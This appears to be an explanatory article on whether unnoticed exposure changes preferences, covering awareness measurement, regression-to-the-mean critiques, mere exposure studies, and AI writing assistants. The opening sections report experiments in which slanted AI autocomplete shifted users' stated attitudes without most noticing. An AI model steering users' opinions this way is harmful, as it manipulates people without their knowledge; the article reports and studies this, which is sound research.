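# Can unattended exposure change preferences, and does it matter for AI built into everyday interfaces?

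## What counts as unattended exposure, and what counts as a changed preference?

Unattended exposure occurs when a word, image, product or opinion reaches a person's senses while they are attending to something else. Researchers and journalists also use the phrase loosely for words too faint to see and influences that nobody notices, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Psychologists have argued for more than half a century about whether these kinds of exposure change what people like, choose or believe. The question is now a practical one because AI systems finish sentences, summarise search results and rank posts.

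A volunteer in a laboratory stares at the middle of a screen, trying to see whatever appears there. A word appears for ten milliseconds before a pattern of lines, called a mask, replaces it. The volunteer reports seeing only the lines. The word was subliminal, meaning that it was too brief, too faint or too well masked to be perceived consciously.

An AI writing assistant might offer to complete someone's answer to an online survey about whether the death penalty should be legal, with suggestions that all lean against it. The writer can see the suggestions and accept or ignore them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, ran two experiments of this kind with 2,582 people and found that participants' expressed attitudes moved toward the AI's side. Most participants noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. According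 to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, the shift appeared even among people who used none of the suggested text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had earlier found a similar shift on the question of whether social media is good for society.

The two influences differ, though both could be called "unconscious". The volunteer never saw the word, whereas the survey-taker saw the whole text but did not notice its influence. The result with the writing assistant would still hold even if subliminal words had no effect on anybody. So there are two separate questions. Does exposure that people fail to notice change their preferences? And how much do worries about AI in everyday software depend on such an effect?

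### Attention and four kinds of awareness

Attention is the selective processing of what reaches the senses. Awareness here means that information is available for a person to report, reason about and act on. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) describes attention as the gatekeeper to awareness.

Whether someone attends to a stimulus is separate from whether they can see it. According to *Latent Memory of Unattended Stimuli Reactivated by Practice*, a mask can make a stimulus fully invisible even to someone attending to it, which is the volunteer's situation. The reverse happens in the famous gorilla experiment, where viewers count basketball passes while a woman in a gorilla suit walks through the scene for five seconds, and about half of them fail to report her. Morris uses "preconscious", a term from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, for stimuli like the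 gorilla that are strong enough to notice but go unattended. Looking in the right place would reveal the gorilla but not the masked word. Incidental exposure means meeting something visible while attending to something else, and it includes most advertising that people scroll past.

Researchers disagree about how separate attention and consciousness are. *Task-induced attention load guides and gates unconscious semantic interference* describes two views. Some researchers hold that each can occur without the other, while others hold that nothing becomes conscious without some attention. People also sometimes see things they do not report seeing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that people who denied noticing an unexpected object could, as a group, still report its colour, shape and location better than chance.

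Awareness can be divided further by what a person is aware of. Suppose an advertiser spends a month showing a new soft drink beside pictures of sunny beaches, and a viewer comes to like the drink. She may know that she saw the drink (stimulus awareness), that it regularly appeared with beaches (contingency awareness), that she likes it (awareness of her own attitude), and that the beaches are part of the reason (influence awareness). Any of these can be missing while others are present. For example, many people could describe the advertisements in detail and sincerely deny that the beaches affected them.

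Influence awareness is the hardest kind to get, because a viewer can't know that the advertisements changed her mind without knowing what she would have thought if she hadn't seen them. Experimenters get around this by comparing groups, which shows whether the average view changed but usually not whose views changed. A participant who insists that nothing affected her may therefore be right. Morris suggests that people may also miss influences on their own judgement in the way they miss the gorilla, because they attend to the topic and not to how they are reaching a view. If so, training could make some hidden influences noticeable. He offers this as a hypothesis, and his evidence, largely from therapy and meditation, is indirect.

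| Case | Where attention goes | Aware of the stimulus? | Aware of the pairing or slant? | Aware of own attitude? | Aware of the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal flash | Often straight at it | No | No | Usually | No |
| Ignored banner advertisement | Elsewhere on the page | Faintly or not at all | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| AI writing suggestion | On the text, if briefly | Yes | Mostly not | Usually | Mostly not |
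| Openly persuasive chatbot | On the argument | Yes | Yes | Usually | Of the attempt, yes; of its effect, not always |

The entries on the slant and influence of writing suggestions follow what Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured. The rest describe typical cases, and individuals will differ. For example, someone who needs shoes may well notice a banner for them. Slant shares a column with pairings because both are regularities. A single suggestion against the death penalty looks like a reasonable sentence, and only someone who keeps track of what comes up with the topic every time, and what never does, would notice the slant.

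### Liking, choosing, holding an opinion, holding a value

"Preference" also needs a careful definition, because everyday speech uses the word for almost any leaning. In stricter usage, a preference is a ranking of options, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of an object, and a value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many options.

Liking for something new and neutral, such as an irregular shape nobody has seen before, is among the easiest preferences to change. The person has no earlier opinion of it and nothing at stake, so a slight influence can show up in their ratings.

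Choosing a drink is different from liking it, because the choice also depends on the alternatives, thirst, habit and price. Suppose someone rates cola at 8 out of 10 and lemonade at 5, and an advertisement raises lemonade to 5.5. Their attitude has changed, but they still choose cola. A poster by the till, on the other hand, may change what a customer buys by reminding them that lemonade exists, without changing how much they like it.

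A policy opinion usually comes with reasons and factual beliefs, and often with loyalty to a party or group. It can change while the value behind it stays the same. For example, someone who cares most about not punishing the innocent might support the death penalty, then oppose it after reading about wrongful convictions. A researcher would need more than a single survey answer soon after an exposure to show that a value had changed. Related judgements, such as views on sentencing and parole, would need to change together and still be changed some time later.

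A result about one of these therefore may not apply to another. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender bias, cites earlier findings that counter-stereotypical examples can briefly shift people's implicit biases, that lasting change is difficult, and that weaker attitudes respond more readily to credible new evidence. Epley and Savitsky (1999) similarly distinguish subliminal perception, in which a person only registers something below the threshold of awareness, from subliminal persuasion, which requires an effect on attitudes or behaviour. Even plentiful evidence of subliminal perception would not prove that subliminal persuasion occurs.

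People who dismiss the worry about AI tend to overlook that visible text could change opinions quite easily even if repetition barely affects anyone's liking for shapes. Unlike an unfamiliar shape, a suggested sentence about the death penalty contains reasons, and opinions respond to reasons.

### How researchers measure a change

With an explicit measure, people report their evaluation of something, while with an implicit measure, researchers infer it from people's speed or errors in another task. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, used both to study how 105 people in Cologne evaluated baked goods, an unthreatening subject. For the explicit measure, participants rated their liking for foods such as croissants, crispbread and cake from 1 to 7. The implicit measure was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which they sorted pictures and words to one side or the other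 of a screen. In one block of 40 trials, bread shared a side with positive words and croissants with negative ones, and in a later block the pairing was reversed. Someone who sorts faster when croissants share a side with positive words gets a score that favours croissants.

People seem to be largely aware of the attitudes that implicit tests measure. Gawronski (2019) traces the claim that these attitudes are unconscious to a difference in method. People must know their attitude to report it accurately on an explicit measure, but an implicit measure doesn't require that knowledge. This leaves open whether they have it. Goedderz and Hahn's participants predicted their results before taking the tests, and their predictions matched the pattern of their scores about as well as in a comparison sample who had predicted their biases toward social groups. In the original study of this kind, also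 about social groups, the median correlation between a person's predictions and scores was 0.65. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* shows that what the IAT measures is still in dispute. A shift on an implicit test alone is therefore weak evidence that a person's attitude has changed without their knowing.

Researchers commonly report the size of a change as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). For example, *The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026), an analysis of app reviews, found that apps with AI features averaged 3.28 stars and apps without them 3.87. The gap is 0.59 stars and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so d is roughly 0.4. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher-scoring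 group scores higher than a random member of the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Nobody could notice an effect of that size in one person, but it may matter across millions of people.

The star ratings are useful for practising the arithmetic, but not for much else. Cohen's d measures the size of a gap but doesn't show what caused it. When Kraishan added controls such as review length and the number of reviews, the sign reversed and AI features were associated with higher ratings. The averages are also inconsistent. In the data that Kraishan breaks down by category, AI apps average between 3.42 and 3.90 stars in every category, which can't combine to give an overall average of 3.28.

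Publication bias means that significant results are published more often than null ones, and it can greatly inflate a published d. Suppose an exposure has a true effect of 0.1, and many laboratories test it with 20 people in each group. A study that small reaches statistical significance, by the usual standard, only if the observed d is about 0.64 or more. If journals publish only the significant results in the expected direction, every published study overstates the effect at least sixfold. With 1,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.09, so large studies deserve much more weight than small ones.

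In research on the gorilla effect, Nartker and colleagues describe a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which correcting for publication bias removed the evidence that people process things they fail to notice. They then tested about 25,000 participants and found that people were sensitive to such things. The correction had shown only that the earlier studies could not establish this sensitivity, not that it didn't exist.

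Preregistration, the main defence, means that researchers fix their methods and analysis before they collect data. They then cannot pick whichever analysis came out well, and a study that finds nothing still leaves a record. A preregistered replication repeats an earlier study under those rules. Williams-Ceci and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments, which is a good reason to take the shift they found seriously, but preregistration doesn't show how long a shift lasts.

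### Ambient AI influence

Ambient AI influence occurs when AI built into a tool that people use for another purpose affects their views without an open attempt to persuade them. Examples include sentence completion in an email program, the summary above search results, and the ranking of a feed. A chatbot that sets out to talk someone into supporting a tax cut does not count. The influence need not be intended, since a language model may favour one point of view without anybody having chosen that. Jakesch and colleagues started from this possibility.

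Contact with such tools is now common. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, three in ten said they did not, and one in ten were unsure. However, Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that when people in the same survey thought of AI, 29% first thought of chatbots, which they would have to open and talk to, and 3% first thought of search engines.

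Other evidence suggests that many people fail to recognise embedded features as AI. In a survey of 3,975 US adults in late 2024, Gallup (2025) found that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, while 99% reported using at least one of six common products that contain AI. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without realising it. Some of that gap must come from how broad the term is, since a person may know that software is choosing things for her but not call it AI. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that many Americans could recognise common uses of AI, but fewer could identify all six that the survey listed.

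Kraishan's analysis covers far more material, 1,484,633 reviews of 422 apps written between January 2024 and January 2025, but supports the point less well. About 47% of the apps had AI features, yet only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI, and Kraishan infers that AI often works without users being aware of it. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because reviewers of an app without AI have no reason to mention it. Among reviews of apps with AI features, the share was 23.7%. Mentions, which Kraishan detected with a list of 74 terms, are also a poor measure of awareness, since a reviewer may know that a photo editor uses AI but prefer to complain about the subscription. Kraishan concedes that interviews or diaries would be needed to tell whether users are unaware of the AI, do not think of it as AI or consider it irrelevant. The monthly share of reviews mentioning AI also rose from 8.3% to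 14.7% over the period, so the overall figures may already understate how often people notice it.

Failing to recognise AI is separate from the four kinds of awareness in the table. Someone can read a search summary with full attention and not know that software wrote it. Someone else can know that an AI is finishing her sentences and not notice that its suggestions favour one side. The first person would learn something from an "AI-generated" label, but the second would already know what it says.

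## How can an experiment show that someone was not aware?

Experiments on unconscious influence usually rely on what psychologists call a dissociation, in which people respond to something on one measure but show no sign of knowing about it on another. Researchers then attribute the response to an influence outside awareness. The lack of awareness is harder to establish than the response, because people can fail an awareness test for many reasons besides being unaware.

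In a search task called contextual cuing, for example, participants look for a letter T among eleven Ls and press a key to report which way it points. Half of the displays repeat with the T in the same place, and people gradually become faster on those than on new displays. Afterwards, the experimenter mixes old and new displays and asks which ones look familiar. If people do no better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious. Search times are an indirect measure because nobody mentions the repetition during the search, while the familiarity question is a direct measure because it asks about the repetition.

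### What to ask, and when

The experimenter first has to choose which kind of awareness to test. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), written by 32 researchers with differing views, counts a stimulus as conscious if the person could report having perceived it when asked. It excludes cases where people perceive a stimulus but miss its effect on them, as happens when someone uses a slanted writing assistant.

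It also matters when researchers ask people what they saw. In the 1980s the psychologist Anthony Marcel flashed words such as "salt" and then masked them. People could not recall or identify the word, but they processed a related word, such as "pepper", better when it came next. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *On the other side of the mirror*, point out that researchers who ask about visibility only after a study can't tell a word that nobody saw from one that people saw dimly and then forgot. A driver may notice every red light on the way to work and be unable to say an hour later how many there were. Poor memory at the end of an experiment is therefore weak evidence that people were unaware during it.

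Experimenters can ask after every trial instead, as one study of repeated exposure did. But people who expect a question about hidden words start looking for them, so asking may create the awareness it is supposed to measure.

An open question, such as "Did you notice anything unusual?", will miss people who noticed something but weren't sure enough to mention it, or who thought that admitting it would spoil the study. A forced-choice question can detect fainter knowledge because everyone has to pick an answer, but it must ask about the knowledge people are using. In studies of artificial grammar, people look at strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They often judge well but cannot state the rules. They may be noticing that some new strings look like old ones, and a question about the rules would not reveal that.

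The deepest disagreement is about whether to believe what people say they saw. A subjective measure relies on their reports, while an objective measure tests whether they can tell one stimulus from another over many trials. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an 1898 experiment in which Boris Sidis showed people a card from so far away that they saw only a dim, blurred spot. They said they were merely guessing which letter or number was on it, but they were right far more often than chance would predict. They were therefore unaware of the character by a subjective measure but aware of it by an objective one.

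Both standards have a known weakness. Subjective measures miss some awareness because cautious people say "no" when they have a faint impression. Objective measures may overcount awareness, since a correct guess could come from unconscious perception. More data would not settle which standard is right. Stockart and colleagues reached two-thirds agreement on ten recommendations and listed nine issues on which they could not. In a commentary on their article, *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips argues that deep disagreement would remain even if every laboratory followed the recommendations.

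### Short tests miss awareness

*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, which included 181 analyses of awareness tests. The result was not significant in 78.5% of the analyses, and researchers generally took this to mean that people were unaware. But 21.5% were significant, when chance alone should have produced about 5%.

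Ninety-six of the results had enough detail to pool. Their average effect was 0.31 in the direction of awareness, measured with a version of d for comparisons within the same people. The median study had 16 participants. If the true effect is 0.31, a study of that size has about a 21% chance of reaching significance, which is almost exactly the proportion that did. It would need 84 participants to have an 80% chance.

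The tests were also short, rarely with more than 40 trials, and a short test can miss real knowledge. In one experiment by Smyth and Shanks, awareness was not significantly above chance on 24 trials but was on 96. Suppose someone firmly remembers two of the 12 repeated displays and guesses about everything else. She will call about 58% of the repeated displays familiar, compared with 50% of the new ones. A test of 16 people with 24 trials each can easily miss a gap of that size, even though remembering two displays may be enough to speed up her average search.

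Publication bias usually favours significant results, but a researcher who wants to report unconscious learning needs a non-significant result on the awareness test. A small study with a short test makes that likely. This can happen without dishonesty, since many of the studies were about something else, such as working memory, and routinely included a quick awareness check.

Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning was conscious, but their results don't establish this. An average above chance shows that some people recognised some displays, but not that recognising them made anyone faster. In a separate analysis, most individual results slightly favoured no awareness, but none did strongly. The safer conclusion is that these tests could not have shown that people were unaware, even if they were.

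### Selecting the people who score at chance

When a group as a whole scores above chance on the awareness test, researchers often keep only the participants who scored at chance and check whether they still show the effect. Shanks explains why this is not a reliable way to find the people who were truly unaware.

Suppose people's true ability to detect a hidden word, meaning the score they would get on an endlessly long test, averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Pure guessing would average 50%. If the experimenter gives each person only 20 trials, luck adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11 points, just as 20 tosses of a fair coin often give 8 or 12 heads.

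A participant who scores 50% may be guessing, or she may have some ability and have been unlucky. Only about one person in 40 has a true score as low as 50%, while many are close to 60%, so bad luck is the much more likely explanation. Squaring the two standard deviations gives variances of 25 for true ability and about 121 for luck, so true differences account for 25/146, or about 17%, of the variation in scores. On average, then, only 17% of her 10-point shortfall from the mean of 60% reflects lower ability, and her expected true score is 60 − 1.7, or about 58%.

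About a quarter of the participants would score 50% or less, but their true average would be about 57%. Because of regression to the mean, they would average about that if the experimenter tested them again. If hidden words affect people only to the extent that people can detect them, this supposedly unaware group will still show an effect.

A longer test helps a lot. Someone who scores 50% on 100 trials has an expected true score of about 55%, while someone who scores 50% on 500 trials has one below 52%. These figures also depend on who is in the sample. If half of the participants really were guessing, a score of 50% would be better evidence of unawareness, but the experimenter usually can't know whether they were.

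Shanks made the same point with 200 simulated people. Each person had a single store of knowledge that determined both their awareness score and their speed-up on an indirect task, with separate random noise added to each measure. The simulation contained no unconscious process, yet those who scored zero or below on awareness still had an average speed-up of 64 milliseconds, compared with 101 milliseconds for the whole group.

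He then looked at real data from 40 people in a contextual cuing experiment. Fourteen scored at or below chance on the first half of an awareness test, and these 14 had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated displays than on new ones. By the usual reasoning, they had learned unconsciously. But on the second half of the awareness test, nine improved and only two got worse, and their average rose by 8 percentage points, so that as a group they were no longer at chance.

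In a more famous case, Sklar and colleagues reported unconscious arithmetic in 2012. They showed subtractions such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one eye and flashed patterns at the other to keep participants unaware of the subtractions. Participants then read a number aloud slightly faster if it was the right answer. But 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance on a test of whether they could see the subtractions. The researchers excluded 25 people and found a speed-up of 15 milliseconds in the other 17, with a margin of error from 7 to 23. By Shanks's formula, regression to the mean alone would produce a speed-up of about 7 milliseconds, just inside that margin.

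Shanks calls the result "a statistical inevitability", which is too strong. His account predicts a smaller speed-up in the selected group than in the whole sample, but the selected group's was larger, at 15 milliseconds compared with 11. As he says, the difference may be due to chance with so few people, but such a small sample also can't rule out a real unconscious effect. He adds that the eight people who scored at or below chance showed no reliable speed-up, but eight is far too few for that to mean much by the standards he and Vadillo apply to awareness tests.

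Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed the regression argument in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Shanks suggests using the odd-numbered trials to select people and the even-numbered ones to check that they are still at chance or, better still, adjusting the display for each person in advance so that nobody needs to be excluded. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose keeping the selection but requiring positive evidence that each person lacks the knowledge. They use Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer would drop the selection and study how direct and indirect measures diverge.

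### How unaware people come to look aware

Luck can also raise scores. A person who guesses on all 20 trials has about a one in four chance of scoring 60% or more, and an experimenter with a strict cut-off would exclude her as aware. Each such exclusion shrinks the sample, which makes a real unconscious effect harder to find.

Doyen and colleagues explain that a stimulus weakened until people fail even the most sensitive test of awareness may be too weak to affect them, consciously or not. An experiment using it would find no unconscious influence even if a slightly stronger stimulus could produce one. *Zero awareness remains problematic*, another commentary on Stockart and colleagues, argues that research may benefit more from a different strategy.

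People can also work out the right answer afterwards. Suppose the woman who saw the soft drink advertisements has no memory of the beaches. When the experimenter asks whether the drink appeared with pleasant or unpleasant pictures, she guesses "pleasant" because she likes the drink. The experimenter records that she knew about the pairing, and will wrongly assume that this knowledge made her like the drink. In one well-known conditioning experiment, the conclusion has depended on which of several awareness criteria the researchers applied.

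The same problem affects research on whether people know their implicit evaluations, the attitudes that implicit tests measure. Goedderz and Hahn's participants predicted their scores fairly well, but accurate predictions don't by themselves show this kind of self-knowledge. Someone who knows that she loves croissants can predict her score by assuming that it will match that preference.

*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments, with 6,794 participants, that separate these explanations. The researchers created new evaluations in the laboratory, pushing people's stated evaluations one way and their implicit evaluations the other. People who could sense their implicit evaluation directly should have predicted the test result correctly, while people reasoning from what they consciously thought should have got the direction wrong.

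On average, people mispredicted their test scores, and their predictions moved in the same direction as their stated evaluations. Individuals' predictions were somewhat related to their scores (a coefficient of 0.30), but almost entirely because of people whose two evaluations agreed. The coefficient was 0.35 for that group and 0.06, close to zero, for people whose evaluations conflicted. In an earlier report on this line of work, with 4,448 participants, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris also concluded that people infer their implicit attitudes and do not observe them directly.

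This weakens the case that people are aware of the attitudes that implicit tests measure. People still predict their scores well in ordinary cases, which *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends to other implicit measures and prediction tasks, but it is unclear how they do it. The task in these experiments was also unusually hard, because the procedure shifted stated evaluations much more than implicit ones (0.59 compared with 0.22). The stronger reaction may have masked the weaker one when participants looked inward. An attitude held for years could be easier to sense.

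### A general critique, and what it leaves out

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, applied standards like these to much of the research on decisions. They distinguished several points at which a person might lack awareness. A doctor, for instance, might overlook a symptom, notice it without knowing that it predicts a disease, or know that it does but misjudge how much weight she gives it. In the areas they reviewed, they found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence at any of these points. They concluded that such influences, if they exist, are limited.

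Many commentators agreed with Shanks and Newell. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, accept that nobody has established an "intelligent" unconscious, but they warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. Others asked why a decision should count as conscious until someone proves otherwise. Shanks and Newell's response, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, points to cases where changing a conscious belief changes what people do. For example, someone who learns that a light switch is disconnected stops pressing it. They say there is no equally clear case in which a state that people cannot report changes what they do.

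The light switch example shows that conscious beliefs can cause behaviour, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show that they are the only cause. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* raises the harder objection that a person may know what influenced her even if that knowledge wasn't conscious, or had no effect, when she decided. Shanks and Newell concede that many awareness tests pick up knowledge that people may have put together after the decision. Their own standards therefore also leave some uncertainty about the conscious influences they favour.

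Newell and Shanks's critique also depends on what they count as an unconscious influence. In a study from the 1970s, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, said they had chosen it for its quality, and denied that position had mattered. Newell and Shanks think the denials were correct. If people looked from left to right and preferred each pair that seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up with the last pair while thinking only about quality. On this account, position affected the order in which they looked but was not their reason for choosing. This explanation is plausible, though the original study did not ask people whether they had compared the pairs this way.

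Newell and Shanks treat forgotten advice similarly. A man who orders spinach because he believes it is healthy knows why he ordered it, even if he has forgotten that he got the belief from his mother. By this reasoning, someone who opposes the death penalty because innocent people may die also knows why she opposes it, even if she took the argument from a writing assistant an hour ago and has not noticed that all its suggestions favored the same side. Newell and Shanks would not call that an unconscious influence on her decision. But she still does not know that the software helped change her mind, and their critique gives no reason to doubt that this can happen.

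## Does repeated exposure increase liking when people do not notice it?

People often like something more after encountering it several times, even if it brings them no reward and nobody argues for it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. It is one of the main reasons to believe that people can be influenced without noticing, because some experiments seem to show that it works with images people never consciously saw. Most of the research, though, used things people could easily see, so the effects of visible and hidden exposure need to be considered separately.

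Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, opened with a news report about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The other students were hostile at first, then curious and finally friendly. Zajonc wanted to know whether exposure alone could have this effect. When 100 students chose between opposites such as "able" and "unable", most preferred the more common word in 126 of 154 pairs. But people may talk more about what they like, so this result doesn't show that exposure causes liking.

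Zajonc therefore ran experiments. In one, 72 people saw and pronounced invented "Turkish" words for about two seconds at a time, meeting a given word 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. He then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was on a scale from 0 to 6. He rotated the words so that equal numbers of people saw each word at each frequency. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. The result was similar for Chinese-like characters, which people looked at but did not pronounce.

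Zajonc used "mere" exposure to mean only that a person could perceive the thing, not that it went unnoticed. He told the people who saw the characters to pay close attention. His participants were also guessing what something meant, which is not quite the same as liking it.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten added about as much as going from ten to 100 would. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. If someone has already seen a word 1,000 times, ten more exposures add only 1% to the total.

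### Octagons that nobody recognised

Twelve years later, *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980) tested whether the effect depends on recognizing the stimulus. The experimenters divided 20 irregular black octagons into two sets of ten and showed each of 24 people one set. Each octagon appeared five times, for one millisecond each time, through filters that dimmed the light. The experimenters said the flashes would be too brief to see but asked people to watch closely and acknowledge each one, so people were attending to shapes they could not make out.

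Afterwards, people saw ten pairs of octagons for a full second each. Each pair contained one old octagon and one new one, and people said which they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. They picked the old octagon as familiar 48% of the time, about what guessing would produce, but liked it better 60% of the time.

Someone who guesses on ten pairs will pick the old octagon more than five times in about 38% of attempts, so about nine of the 24 people should have done so by chance on each question. Sixteen did when asked which octagon they liked, but only five did when asked which one they recognized. When people were at least half sure which octagon they liked, they chose the old one 60% to 63% of the time. On the recognition question, people were no more accurate when they were sure of their answer.

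The result is striking for such a small study, but a memory test given at the end is only weak evidence that people were unaware during the flashes. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc had also chosen the brightness and duration by testing other people, some of whom may have seen less than these participants did. With 240 recognition judgements, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so true recognition could have been as high as 54%. That would still be lower than the 60% for liking, and any explanation of the effect has to account for the difference.

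### Why repetition might increase liking

One explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people perceive something. Seeing an octagon makes it slightly easier to perceive the next time. The person feels this ease without knowing where it comes from, and when an experimenter asks how much she likes the octagon, she mistakes the ease for liking. If she remembers seeing it before, she can attribute the ease to that and discount it. On this account, exposure should increase liking most when people don't recognise what they saw.

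Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino, who developed this account, found in 1994 that the effect was weaker when they told people that all the test items were old and stronger when they said all were new. If people can mistake ease for liking, they should also be able to mistake it for other things, and earlier experiments found that repeated items can seem brighter or truer. *The evasive truth* (Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the related illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer to people who have already encountered all or part of it.

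Another possibility is that easy processing is pleasant in itself. Liking would then not depend on people mistaking the source of a feeling, and it should increase even if no one asks for a rating. Hidden exposure could still increase liking if it made an image easier to process, but recognition would not need to weaken the effect. Recognition might even strengthen it, because recognising something can feel like a small success.

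Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues (2014), in *Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect*, looked for signs of fluency during hidden exposure. Pupils widen with mental effort, and people's pupils were smaller on average during exposure when a preference for the hidden patterns later emerged than when it did not. This fits the idea that the patterns had become easier to process, but pupil size doesn't show whether people enjoyed that ease or mistook it for liking the patterns.

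Zajonc preferred an explanation based on safety. In *Mere Exposure* (2001), he compared repetition to classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a bell because food follows it. In mere exposure, the absence of anything bad takes the place of the food. Each harmless encounter makes a person a little more relaxed about the thing encountered, even if she is not aware of it. Zajonc pointed out that the good feeling can spread to completely different things that people have never seen. This is hard to explain by fluency, because nothing has made those things easier to process.

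Finally, people may infer that something is good from how often it appears, since a shape that keeps turning up without causing trouble is probably harmless. This explanation requires people to pick up some information about frequency, although they may draw the conclusion quickly and without noticing. If it is right, hidden exposure should have little effect, and telling people how often something will appear should be enough to change how much they like it. Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, cite their own earlier research, in which such instructions changed scores on implicit tests before people had seen the items the promised number of times. They add that instructions and real exposure may not work in the same way.

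A clear effect of hidden exposure would count against the inference account. Finding no effect would be harder to interpret, because an experimenter can hide an image so well that viewers never come to process it more easily or register it as harmless.

### Are hidden exposures stronger than visible ones?

In 1989, Bornstein pooled more than 200 experiments on mere exposure and found that the effect was considerably larger when people had not consciously perceived the stimuli. Many psychologists and marketing researchers took this to mean that recognition weakens the effect. Stafford and Grimes (2012), in *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, point out that only nine of the studies used subliminal exposure. Those nine also differed from the rest in other ways, and Bornstein first suggested that people who see only flashes may be less likely to get bored. With so few studies, some unpublished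 failures could also change the average a lot.

Bornstein and D'Agostino then compared the two kinds of exposure directly in experiments published in 1992. People saw some images for 5 milliseconds and others for 500, up to 20 times each. Repetition helped people recognise the 500-millisecond images but not the 5-millisecond ones. It made people like both kinds more, and the increase was larger for the images they could not recognise.

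In 2007, Newell and Shanks got a different result in three experiments with exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds. Liking increased only for the images that people saw most often and for longest, which were also the ones they recognised best. The two sets of experiments used different exposure times, and 40 milliseconds is eight times as long as 5. But if exposure increased liking more when people did not notice it, the 40-millisecond exposures should have had some effect.

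In both comparisons, the hidden images were also shown more briefly, so awareness and duration changed together. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem. Bornstein's pooled results showed stronger effects for exposures of less than a second than for longer ones. An advantage for 5 milliseconds over 500 could therefore come from the shorter exposure, which leaves less time for boredom, rather than from the lack of awareness.

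Other experiments found no effect from exposure that people did not notice. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments to test whether meaningful images would work better than meaningless ones. Meaning made no difference, and they could not reproduce the basic effect for images that people did not recognise. Pestonji, in *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, found no effect in three experiments that compared subliminal and visible exposure. Because the visible images failed as well, these results are better evidence that the effect can be fragile than that it depends on awareness. The effect appeared when Pestonji then followed the methods of two older studies that had reported strong effects.

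Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, lists several published studies that failed to find the effect, with both visible and hidden exposure, and suspects that more were never published. Nobody knows how many, but the suspicion is reasonable. Textbooks presented the effect as robust for decades, so a student who failed to find it would probably have blamed the experiment.

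The positive studies are also less convincing than their number suggests. Van Dessel and colleagues re-examined three reports that subliminal exposure had changed scores on implicit tests. They calculated Bayes factors for an effect against no effect, and all but one were below 3, which statisticians conventionally treat as barely worth mentioning. The exception, from Kawakami and Yoshida's 2015 experiment, was about 28, which counts as strong evidence. That experiment is worth repeating because the other results were so much weaker.

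### Hiding an image for a full second

De Zilva and colleagues separated awareness from duration by using continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a still image while the other sees a rapidly changing series of high-contrast patterns. The person usually sees only the patterns, because the brain suppresses the still image instead of blending the two views. A good display can keep an image out of awareness for nearly a minute, while a mask works only if the image is shown extremely briefly.

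In the first experiment, 1,005 psychology students wore glasses with one red and one green lens, so that each eye could be shown a different image. One eye saw flashing patterns. The experiment used 16 meaningless outlines. Half were shown only to the other eye and were supposed to stay hidden. The rest were shown to both eyes, on top of the flashing patterns in one, and were easy to see. Each outline appeared 0, 1, 10 or 20 times, for one second each time.

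After every exposure, students pressed a key to say whether they had seen an outline. A few trials contained no outline, and the researchers dropped 73 students who too often claimed to see one on those trials. If a student reported even once seeing an outline that was meant to be hidden, the researchers removed that outline from the student's results. At the end, students rated how pleasant each outline was and how sure they were that they had seen it before.

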